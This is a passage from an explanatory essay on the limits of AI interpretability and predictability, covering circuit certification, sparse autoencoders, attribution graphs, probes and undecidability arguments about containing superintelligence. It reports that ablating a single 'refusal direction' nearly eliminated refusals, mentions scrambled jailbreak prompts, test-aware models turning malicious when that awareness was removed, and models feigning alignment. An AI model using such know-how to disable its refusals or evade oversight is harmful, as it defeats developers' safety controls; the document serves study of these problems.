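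Another experiment in the same paper shows how a second kind of test can rule out an explanation. In a smaller model that answered questions about capitals, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But hardly anything changed when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on other questions, because that activity was nearly the same for every question. The model needed those neurons to answer well, but they apparently held no information about any particular capital.

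### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. It may be good enough if it lets people predict what the network will do, or change it in the way they want. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so people can calculate the path of a ball without knowing which version is true.

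This reply works when the competing explanations agree about everything that matters. But suppose a model refuses to write malware, and two explanations fit all the tests. The refusal depends either on recognising that the program would do harm or on the word "malware". These explanations predict different responses to a request that describes the same program without using the word. Researchers who have thought of both can try such a request, but those who stopped looking after the first may not know to try it. So safety work doesn't need to narrow the explanations down to one, as long as those that remain agree about the dangerous cases.

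The reply doesn't help with unrestricted alignment maps. If such a map "finds" an algorithm in a random network, it can't help anyone predict what the network will do without intervention, because the network will do nothing useful.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the mechanism either. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the simplicity criterion left more than one explanation, and they question dismissing a completely different candidate just because it has one more unit. They suggest that an explanation should include a reason for leaving out the rest of the network and be tested in several independent ways. But they think it's possible that no realistic set of requirements would leave only one explanation.

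### How many experiments a claim needs

Instead of asking for the whole mechanism, researchers can ask whether one particular claim about it is true. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint, work out which claims experiments can settle and how many experiments that takes. A typical claim is that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer to a question. (Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information from one token to another.)

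The theory compares the real mechanism with the mechanisms that would make the claim false. A few experiments are enough to rule out those that would give very different results. The hardest to rule out is the one whose results would look most like the real ones. The information distance, D*, measures how much evidence an average experiment gives for the real mechanism over that alternative when researchers divide their trials among the available experiments in the best way.

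If D* is zero, the rival gives exactly the same results, and no number of these experiments can establish the claim. If D* is above zero, researchers can certify the claim, which means using a procedure that has at most a chance α of asserting it when it is false. On average, a procedure that is sure to reach a verdict on a true claim then needs at least

log(1/α) / D*

experiments, where log is the natural logarithm. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is log 20, or about 3. If D* is 0.01, the minimum is therefore about 300. Each experiment adds 0.01 on average to the logarithm of the odds against the rival, and it takes about 300 of them to bring the odds to 20 to 1.

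He and colleagues applied this to a small network and the claim that at most three of its units carry a certain piece of information. They counted a set of units as carrying it if interchange interventions on the set succeeded more than 90% of the time. In one version of the network, the best set succeeded 94% of the time, and the closest rival is a mechanism where it succeeds exactly 90% of the time. The information distance between these two success rates is

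0.94 × log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102,

which gives a minimum of 293 interventions. In versions where the best set was closer to the threshold, the number rose steeply:

| Success rate of the best set | Minimum average number of interventions | Median number actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |

Halving the gap between the set's true success rate and the claimed threshold roughly quadruples the number of samples needed, because the information distance shrinks with the square of the gap. When the gap was a thousandth of a percentage point, the minimum was more than five billion samples, so certifying such a claim is possible in principle but impractical. Researchers can often avoid the problem by claiming a little less, for example that the set succeeds more than 85% of the time.

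When D* is zero, a tester faces the same problem as with the sealed calculator. He and colleagues constructed two small networks, one with feedback loops and one where information flows along a simple chain. When a tester sets the input and reads the output two steps later, the two behave identically, so no number of such tests can tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. A developer, who has the weights, can therefore easily identify a mechanism that is impossible to identify from the model's replies alone, which are all an outside tester sees.

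### Claims that researchers have certified

He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state. The networks had to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Even a perfect score on a task is therefore little evidence of how a network does it.

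They next tested seven language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were the one with Mary and John, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each set of tests, the researchers recorded claims of the form "at most *k* heads are enough" and predicted how many interventions each would take. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the claims.

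Models that were equally good at a task again differed internally. Three models from the same family named capitals almost perfectly, but the smallest set of attention heads sufficient for the task had two heads in the model with 1.5 billion weights and three in both the smaller and the larger model.

One of the certified mechanisms matters directly for safety. In five models, the researchers found that refusals depended on a single direction in the internal activity (a particular pattern across many units). The models normally refused 65% to 91% of 572 harmful requests. After the researchers removed the direction, none refused more than 1.4%. Certifying that such a direction existed took at most 200 queries per model. This knowledge is as useful to anyone who has the weights and wants to disable the refusals as it is to a developer.

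The certificates are stricter than ordinary practice, in which researchers try a circuit on a batch of prompts and report its score. In a comparison on smaller language models, He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the best circuit's score, so the claim that a circuit reached it was false. Testing every candidate on 100 prompts still produced this false claim 38% of the time, and testing on 2,000 prompts produced it 16% of the time. The certificate method never produced it in 3,600 attempts.

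None of this shows which of the XOR explanations is correct. Researchers can certify that some set of at most three heads is enough without identifying what the heads compute or choosing among the sets that would work, even if there are ten. To show that no smaller set is enough, they have to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the pairs of heads in a model took between about 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

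The 220 certificates took about 340,000 interventions, far fewer than the roughly eight million used earlier to find promising sets of heads and estimate their success rates.

### Why searching for circuits is hard

Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096. A group of 100 neurons has about 10^30 subsets, too many for anyone to test one by one. The problem is still decidable, because the search is finite, but solving it in practice depends on whether a more efficient method exists.

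Computer scientists approach such questions by comparing how hard problems are. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Sudoku is an example, since checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most specialists believe none exists.

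Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied this theory to multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also form part of every standard language model. These are some of their results:

| What researchers might want to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input | NP-hard, and hard to approximate |
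| A circuit below a given size that reproduces the output on every input | Probably harder still, and hard to approximate |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-hard, and hard to approximate |
| A few neurons which, given their activity from another input, produce that input's output | NP-hard, and hard to approximate |
| The number of circuits that reproduce the output | Hard |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a chosen group | Hard in general, feasible if the group is small |
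| Neurons that respond to one list of inputs and not to another | Quick |
| A circuit that reproduces the output on one input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without | Quick |

"Hard to approximate" means, for example, that no fast algorithm can always find a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest one, unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong. Restricting the problem to networks with few layers doesn't make it easier in general.

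The circuit in the last row is called quasi-minimal, and it is easy to find. If the neurons are deleted one at a time, in any order, some deletion must break the network, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't. A binary search can find such a deletion. It first tests the network with half of the neurons deleted, then searches the later deletions if the network still works and the earlier ones if it doesn't. Each test halves the range left to search, so a million neurons take about 20 tests. The neurons left just before the breaking deletion form a working circuit that needs the next neuron to be deleted, although many of the others may be superfluous.

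It is easy to find some circuit but hard to find the smallest one. Popular automated methods remove one component at a time and leave it out if the network still shows the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that these methods work as well as they do because they find quasi-minimal circuits. That would also explain why the circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on inputs the researchers didn't test.

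### Whether trained networks are the hard cases

The hardness results are worst-case claims, and the networks that developers train may be much easier to analyze. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest one is NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that some of the questions about single inputs can be translated into satisfiability, an NP-hard problem that existing solvers often handle well in practice.

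Adolfi and colleagues defend starting with the worst case while so little is known about the structure of trained networks. They accept that this structure might make the search easy, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since current methods often give unreliable circuits. That is weak evidence, because a poor method can fail even on an easy problem.

Known structure can help. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studied the related question of which inputs a system can lose without any of its decisions changing. Under the usual assumptions, even checking whether a single input can be removed is intractable in the worst case. Simas nevertheless answered the question completely for a program that recognised digits from 16 blocks of an image. The program needed only 11 blocks to preserve every decision on 510 test images, but 15 to do so over all 4.3 billion possible combinations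 of block values. Simas didn't have to try every combination, because the program was built from decision trees, which divide the combinations into a manageable number of groups. A neural network doesn't come with such a division, so researchers would have to discover one.

### Circuits with proofs

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits that provably match the network on every input in a range. They joined each network to a copy of a candidate circuit and gave both the same image. A verification program then tried to prove that their outputs never differed by more than a set amount for any change to the image within a small limit. The search removed a component from the circuit only if this proof succeeded without that component.

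For comparison, they ran the same search with tests on sample images instead of proofs, then checked how many of the resulting circuits held over the whole range.

| Images | Circuits that held, found with samples | Circuits that held, found with proofs | Average time with samples | Average time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
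| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

The 100% follows from the design of the method, which keeps only what it can prove. The other circuits' poor results are more informative, because those circuits had passed their tests and the changes to the images were small. The circuits with proofs were also only 2% to 26% larger on average.

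Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit may not be the smallest possible even if removing any single component would break it. Suppose a circuit has three units, one that copies input B and two that both copy input A, and it combines all three with XOR. The two copies of A cancel out, so the output is always B. Removing any one unit breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of A leaves a working circuit with a single unit. Searches that remove one component at a time can therefore get stuck on the larger circuit. Under certain conditions on the tests, adding components never breaks a working circuit, and the researchers prove that a one-at-a-time search then can't get stuck in this way. It may still miss a smaller circuit made of different components, which they look for with a slower method.

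These guarantees are for small image-recognition networks, where the circuits averaged between 7 and 30 neurons or filters (groups of units that look for the same pattern all over an image). Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle the largest models, but they expect the tools to improve. The certificates of He and colleagues already work on a model with 7.6 billion weights, because they only require running the model many times. But they guarantee only an average over prompts of a certain kind. If a set of heads succeeds on 94% of those prompts, the certificate doesn't identify the 6% on which it fails.

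## How much of a large model has been explained

A certificate like those of He and colleagues covers one behaviour, and a large language model has more behaviours than anyone could list. We need something to measure before we can say how much of such a model researchers have explained.

Researchers can measure how much of a model they have explained by describing its internal activity in terms of named concepts and checking how much activity the description leaves out. They can also count how often a circuit, or a simplified copy of the model, gives the same output as the original. Other tests check whether an explanation predicts what happens when researchers interfere with the model, or whether it helps with a practical task such as spotting harmful requests. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

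What an explanation covers also matters. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, distinguish what a network represents from what operations it performs on those representations. Identifying the representations explains part of how the network works, but leaves the operations unexplained.

### Sparse autoencoders

The obvious place to look for concepts is in single neurons, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this:

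1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activity, *x*, which is a long list of numbers for each token.
2. The autoencoder converts *x* into a much longer list of feature activities, most of which are zero.
3. It rebuilds the original activity by adding up one fixed pattern per active feature, multiplied by that feature's activity. The result is *x̂*.
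4. A training program adjusts the autoencoder to reduce ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*. The first term is the reconstruction error, *S* is a penalty that grows with the number and strength of the active features, and λ determines how much the penalty counts.
5. Researchers read the passages where a feature is most active and give it a name.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has three features with the patterns (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for law and (0.6, 0.8) for French. Activity of (3, 4) could be 3 units of cats plus 4 of law, or it could be 5 units of French, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. The penalty favours French, which needs only one feature. That is often a sensible guess, but it is wrong if the text was about a lawsuit over a cat. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so a low error doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses.

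The names researchers give to features can also be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied features in models from their employer, Anthropic, which develops Claude. They checked the features for addition on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and found that they had misnamed several. For example, they had thought one feature represented sums that end in 5, when it represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Nobody can run such a complete check on a feature that seems to represent, say, a harmful request.

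Adding more features lowers the reconstruction error, but the features also become narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the concept had split into many special cases. An explanation with lower error can therefore be harder to use.

### Tracing one answer

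To find out what a model does with its features, Ameisen and colleagues use a relative of the autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. It takes the activity going into a layer and predicts what the neurons in that layer and later ones will produce. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. They use it to draw an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how the active features influence each other and the output on a single prompt:

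1. They run the prompt and record which features are active.
2. They copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and hold them fixed. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong, they add an error term that makes up the difference.
3. They calculate how much each feature adds to each later one by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. A feature with activity 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 adds 1.
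4. They remove the features that have little influence on the output. This typically shrinks the graph by a factor of ten and reduces the share of behaviour it explains by 20%.
5. They group features with related meanings by hand, then test the resulting story by changing those features' activity in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The graph contained a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". It also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

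The researchers then suppressed the Dallas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence for the intermediate step. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends judging an explanation of a network partly by how well it predicts data that wasn't available when the explanation was proposed. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

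### How complete the graphs are

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest one for a small 18-layer model had an error of 11.5%, with a third as many features.

Results for individual prompts vary widely around these averages. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for a program that searches for passwords, with the letters of the request scrambled and oddly capitalised. Haiku refused, but the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. People often use strange prompts like this one to get around a model's safety training, so graphs may be least informative about the prompts that are most important to understand.

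Counting matching outputs is an imperfect way to measure how much of a model has been explained. Adding the error terms makes the copy's output identical to the original's, so this match doesn't show whether the two work in the same way. Without the error terms, the copy of the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary text, because the test left out tokens that the original model got wrong or that were easy to predict. The test is also strict, because a mistake in an early layer can disrupt all the later ones.

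How much of a large model has been explained depends on how much credit a partial explanation gets. Ameisen and colleagues score their graphs of a model's computation in two ways. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important parts of a graph comes from features instead of error terms. The replacement score is stricter, and is higher for explanations that run all the way from the prompt to the output. One of their graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

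The graphs predicted the effects of interventions moderately well. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model (1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly). However, when the researchers changed some activity and compared the whole copy with the original, the two diverged more with every layer. The tests in the case studies could miss errors in a graph's details, because the researchers usually changed several features at once, at whichever layer had the largest effect, and checked only whether other features became more or less active.

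Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what was satisfying, and the prompts weren't a random sample of what people ask. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the estimate doesn't mean that they have explained a quarter of the model.

Part of the reason is that the graphs take the attention patterns as given. If the prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model drew on that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connected the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945 but didn't show the main thing to explain, which is how the model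 recognised 1945 as correct.

The graphs also show only active features, though inactive ones can matter just as much. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. They found this mechanism by comparing a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about a made-up Michael Batkin, but they had to know which questions to compare.

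For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety. If it found no problem in a model, they would treat that as only slight evidence that the model was safe.

Other groups can now check and extend the work, because Anthropic released its tools in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internal features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. People still do much of the labelling. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a way to group features automatically, but reports scores for only two circuits, both about capital cities.

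### When a simpler tool works better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once had two main goals, scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported that they were giving this research a lower priority. They had asked whether autoencoders could help with a task that people care about for its own sake, recognising prompts with harmful intent.

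The simpler alternative was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. Training sets the weights using prompts that people have labelled. The team expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer opportunities to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

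The probes were trained on about 4,000 prompts to a Gemma model with nine billion weights and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests) and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

| What the probe could use | Result |
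|---|---|
| The layer's full activity | Nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompts |
| One autoencoder feature | Couldn't even fit the training prompts |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on familiar kinds of prompts, clearly worse on new ones |
| The activity as rebuilt by the autoencoder | Significantly worse than the full activity on new kinds of prompts |

Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice that the data was flawed because harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets.

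Simpler methods might also have found that flaw. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar insights into bad data without autoencoders. In their tests, autoencoders sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. One possible objection, from the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, is that the comparison used the same layer for every task. If a model represents a concept with a few features in some other layer, this choice hurts the autoencoders more than a probe that can combine everything in the tested layer.

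Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind post, disputed what its experiment showed. He argued that even an autoencoder that perfectly divided a model's activity into human concepts might not improve the probes, because the model may have no single concept that matches what the people labelling the prompts meant by "harmful intent". A linear probe used only to classify prompts also explains nothing, so when it performs best, the task may not have required interpretability.

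This objection is convincing for the probes that used one feature or twenty. It is weaker for the last row of the table, where the probe could use all the activity the autoencoder reconstructed and still did worse. Whatever concepts the model has, some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent was in the part the autoencoder lost. A modest reconstruction error can therefore be misleading, because the missing part may contain the information someone needs.

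The DeepMind team based its decision on more than this experiment. A member of the team told Marks that several other practical tests had failed, that flaws in the features kept emerging and that the few successes seemed rather contrived. The team planned instead to compare related models, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that write out their reasoning. It kept autoencoders for exploring puzzling behaviour when nobody yet knows which concept to train a probe on.

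### Words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that the model could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change to the activity in one layer would change the activity in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. To read some activity *h*, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual last step, which turns final-layer activity into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activity generally makes the model more likely to use, now or later.

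When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The lens also picked up words about introspection, as well as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had recognised that it was being tested. Removing the activity linked to these words could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not.

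Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness is a store of information that many parts of the brain can access. They take no position on whether models have experiences. When they suppressed the representations, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex internal reasoning. This suggests that the lens detects something the model uses.

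The basic version of the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. For a typical concept, the part of the representation that the lens can express accounts for only 6–7% of the variance. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that the method has found something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into results like these after the fact. The words that the lens produces also may not show how the model arrived at them, which attribution graphs try to explain.

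### Whether fuller understanding is within reach

Developers could instead build models that are easier to understand. In an ordinary network, a neuron may connect to thousands of others. Weight-sparse training forces most of the weights to be zero, so researchers have far fewer connections to trace for each neuron. OpenAI presented language models trained this way in November 2025. But understanding a sparse model doesn't explain the ordinary models that people already use.

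*Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in April 2025 that people's failure to understand the AI systems they create is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He nevertheless argued that researchers could reach a reliable understanding in time. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the same year that the whole bottom-up programme, which tries to understand a network from its parts, was misguided.

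The critics can point out that the mechanisms are complicated even for simple prompts, which Lindsey and colleagues call their most consistent finding. The success of linear probes also favours the critics, since a probe starts from a human concept and not from the network's parts. But looking at the parts can reveal things that nobody thought to test. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise each line of a rhyming poem and find a rhyme only at the end. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began a line that had to rhyme with "grab it". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

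Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, expects interpretability to produce partial but useful tools. The post argues that a decent approximation may be enough to investigate strange failures or detect deception, even if nobody ever finds a model's "true" concepts. Marks likewise thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should already be useful. Building such tools is a much less demanding goal than listing every mechanism in a model to make sure that none is dangerous. Evidence that autoencoders are incomplete is a serious problem for the more ambitious goal, but it matters less for a particular investigation.

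It is still uncertain whether even the modest goal can be met for the most worrying failures. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it isn't clear that current methods are good enough for failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They also warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

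Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where labelled examples can't separate two mechanisms. For example, a model that correctly answers questions whose answers the users already know may be reporting what is true or what the users believe, and a probe trained on those examples can't distinguish the two. Another commenter doubted that this would be a problem in practice, because people could put the same effort into collecting better examples, such as questions that users get wrong. But somebody has to know the right answers to label those examples, and for some questions a very capable model may be the only source of them.

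## Arguments that an AI system's actions cannot be predicted

People can often predict what they can't explain. A family may know that their puppy will be at the front door, for example, without knowing why. So researchers might be able to predict what large models will do even if they never fully understand them. Some arguments against this possibility appeal to the superior intelligence of future systems, and others to theorems about computer programs or to processes whose outcome can't be found without going through every step.

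### The argument from superior intelligence

In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that authors in his genre who tried to imagine the far future felt "an opaque wall" across it, and that they face this problem whenever they consider intelligences greater than their own.

Chess makes the idea more precise. A beginner who always knew what the world's best chess program would play next could play those moves himself, and would then be as good as the program. Yampolskiy turned this idea into a proof by contradiction:

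1. A superintelligence is smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. Whoever can predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
4. Whoever can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. That person would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts step 1.

Step 4 is plausible only if the person can predict all the decisions, or at least the hard ones. Anyone can predict a chess program's move when it has only one legal move, and most club players can tell when it will recapture a queen, but that doesn't make them as good as the program. So the proof can establish at most that people will fail to predict some of a superintelligence's decisions. It doesn't establish how many, or whether any of them are dangerous.

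Step 3 is true, but the person may need help to make the prediction. Suppose the beginner has a copy of the chess program on a second computer. If the program always plays the same move in the same position, he can enter each position into the copy and predict every move of the original, although he still can't play chess. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy made the prediction and the beginner only read it out, but then the proof applies only to people without such help. Developers have such help, because they have the model's weights, can run it in advance, and can spend a month studying a decision it makes in a second.

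Running a copy of an AI system to predict its actions is less useful outside chess. The copy shows what the original will do only if it gets the same input, and a system that trades shares or answers emails will get input that nobody has seen yet. If the system is dangerous, testers also have to stop the copy from doing harm.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Someone who can't predict a system's moves may still be able to predict the result. The developers of AlphaZero and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves their programs would make, but they could predict that the programs would play to win. Yudkowsky called this a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

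Yampolskiy accepts this point and lists other things people might predict about a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that its values would largely determine what the world became, and that its creators could influence those values. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Yampolskiy himself predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will adopt the same intermediate goals, because those goals are useful for almost any purpose.

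Predicting the result is enough in chess, because the rules allow only harmless moves. A system whose task is to end a disease has far more options. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have bad side effects. People could correctly predict that the disease will disappear without knowing whether the patients will survive. Being unable to predict single actions is therefore most serious when a system has many options and people haven't stated everything they care about. It matters much less if the system can choose only among a few actions that people have already checked.

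Contributors to Arbital, a website on AI alignment that Yampolskiy quotes, noted that a system can surprise people even if it is less capable than they are overall, because it searches among options that people find hard to handle. Knowledge of a field can limit these surprises. For example, chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will use them to turn lead into gold. The contributors expected many more surprises in human psychology, where even tricks that are now familiar were often unexpected when people discovered them.

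### Bayesian surprise

Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability as Bayesian surprise, the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs. He describes it only in words. The usual formula is the sum of *q* × log₂(*q*/*p*) over all the hypotheses, where *p* is the probability of a hypothesis before the observation and *q* is its probability afterward.

Suppose an observer thinks that a chess program is equally likely to be aggressive or cautious. It then gives up its queen, which an aggressive program would do in 9% of such positions and a cautious one in 1%. The observer should now believe with 90% probability that it is aggressive. The surprise is

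0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

If the observer instead tosses a coin that he knows to be fair, the result doesn't change his beliefs about the coin, so the Bayesian surprise is zero, although nobody could have predicted the toss. The surprise in Suzuki and Wang's inequality, −log₂ *p*, would be one bit. Bayesian surprise therefore fits Yudkowsky's remark that the unpredictability of intelligence is unlike that of a random number generator.

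For the same reason, Bayesian surprise is a poor guide to how well someone can predict. A beginner with no idea what the program would play may learn nothing from seeing the queen sacrifice, in which case his surprise is zero, while a grandmaster who changes her mind about the program's style has a higher surprise. This example also counts against Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. He gives no data for the rule.

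### Whether a program will ever do harm

The argument from undecidability doesn't depend on how smart anyone is. It rests on Rice's theorem, which follows from Turing's result on the halting problem. The proof is a reduction, which means it shows that a procedure for answering some other question about what programs do would also solve the halting problem. For the question "Will this program ever do harm?", it works like this:

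1. Take any program M and any input, and suppose we want to know whether M stops on that input.
2. Write a new program, H. It first runs M on the input as a sealed calculation that can't affect anything outside. If M stops, H deletes the user's files.
3. H does harm if M stops, and otherwise never does.
4. A checker that could tell, for every program, whether it ever does harm would therefore tell us whether M stops. No such checker can exist, because M could be any program at all.

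In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to controlling a superintelligence. They concluded that no general procedure could guarantee containment, even if people could write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a programming language.

Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input, calculate and perhaps stop. It doesn't apply directly to robots, because a robot keeps sensing, planning and acting, and always produces its next action in a finite time. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) gives a version for robots, in which an observer has the robot's program and can watch the robot for any finite period. If robots can have unlimited memory, no algorithm enables the observer to tell, for every robot, whether it will always obey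 a given set of laws or ethical rules.

Watching a robot isn't enough to predict whether it will keep obeying the law. For example, it could run one more step of some program M in each cycle and obey the law only while M is still running. Even if the robot has behaved well for ten years, M might stop tomorrow, and the robot would then stop obeying the law.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also have a result for robots with limited memory: no deterministic device, even one that isn't an algorithm, can feasibly judge from every robot's program whether the robot will always follow the rules in its dealings with another robot. This relies on stronger assumptions, for instance that a robot can read the internal state of any robot it tries to influence. They also mention a narrower case from *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and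 Ziegler, 2014), in which a robot can act ethically only if it can tell whether another agent's program will stop.

### Models that always stop

These results all concern a checker that must work for every program, including programs that nobody has to build. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program, which defeats the checker as in Turing's proof, by applying the checker to its own code and then doing the opposite of what the checker predicts.

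An ordinary neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple steps. Melo and colleagues point out that whether the network will ever give a harmful answer is therefore decidable, if its input has a limited length and there is a computable test for whether an answer is harmful.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could answer the question by trying them all. But Hadad and colleagues' proofs for small image-recognition networks show that researchers can sometimes settle such questions without trying every input.

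A language model that picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities has at least a minute chance of writing almost any text, including a harmful one. Whether it could ever write a given text may therefore be the wrong question, since the answer is nearly always yes. Developers need to know how likely the text is, which they can estimate from tests.

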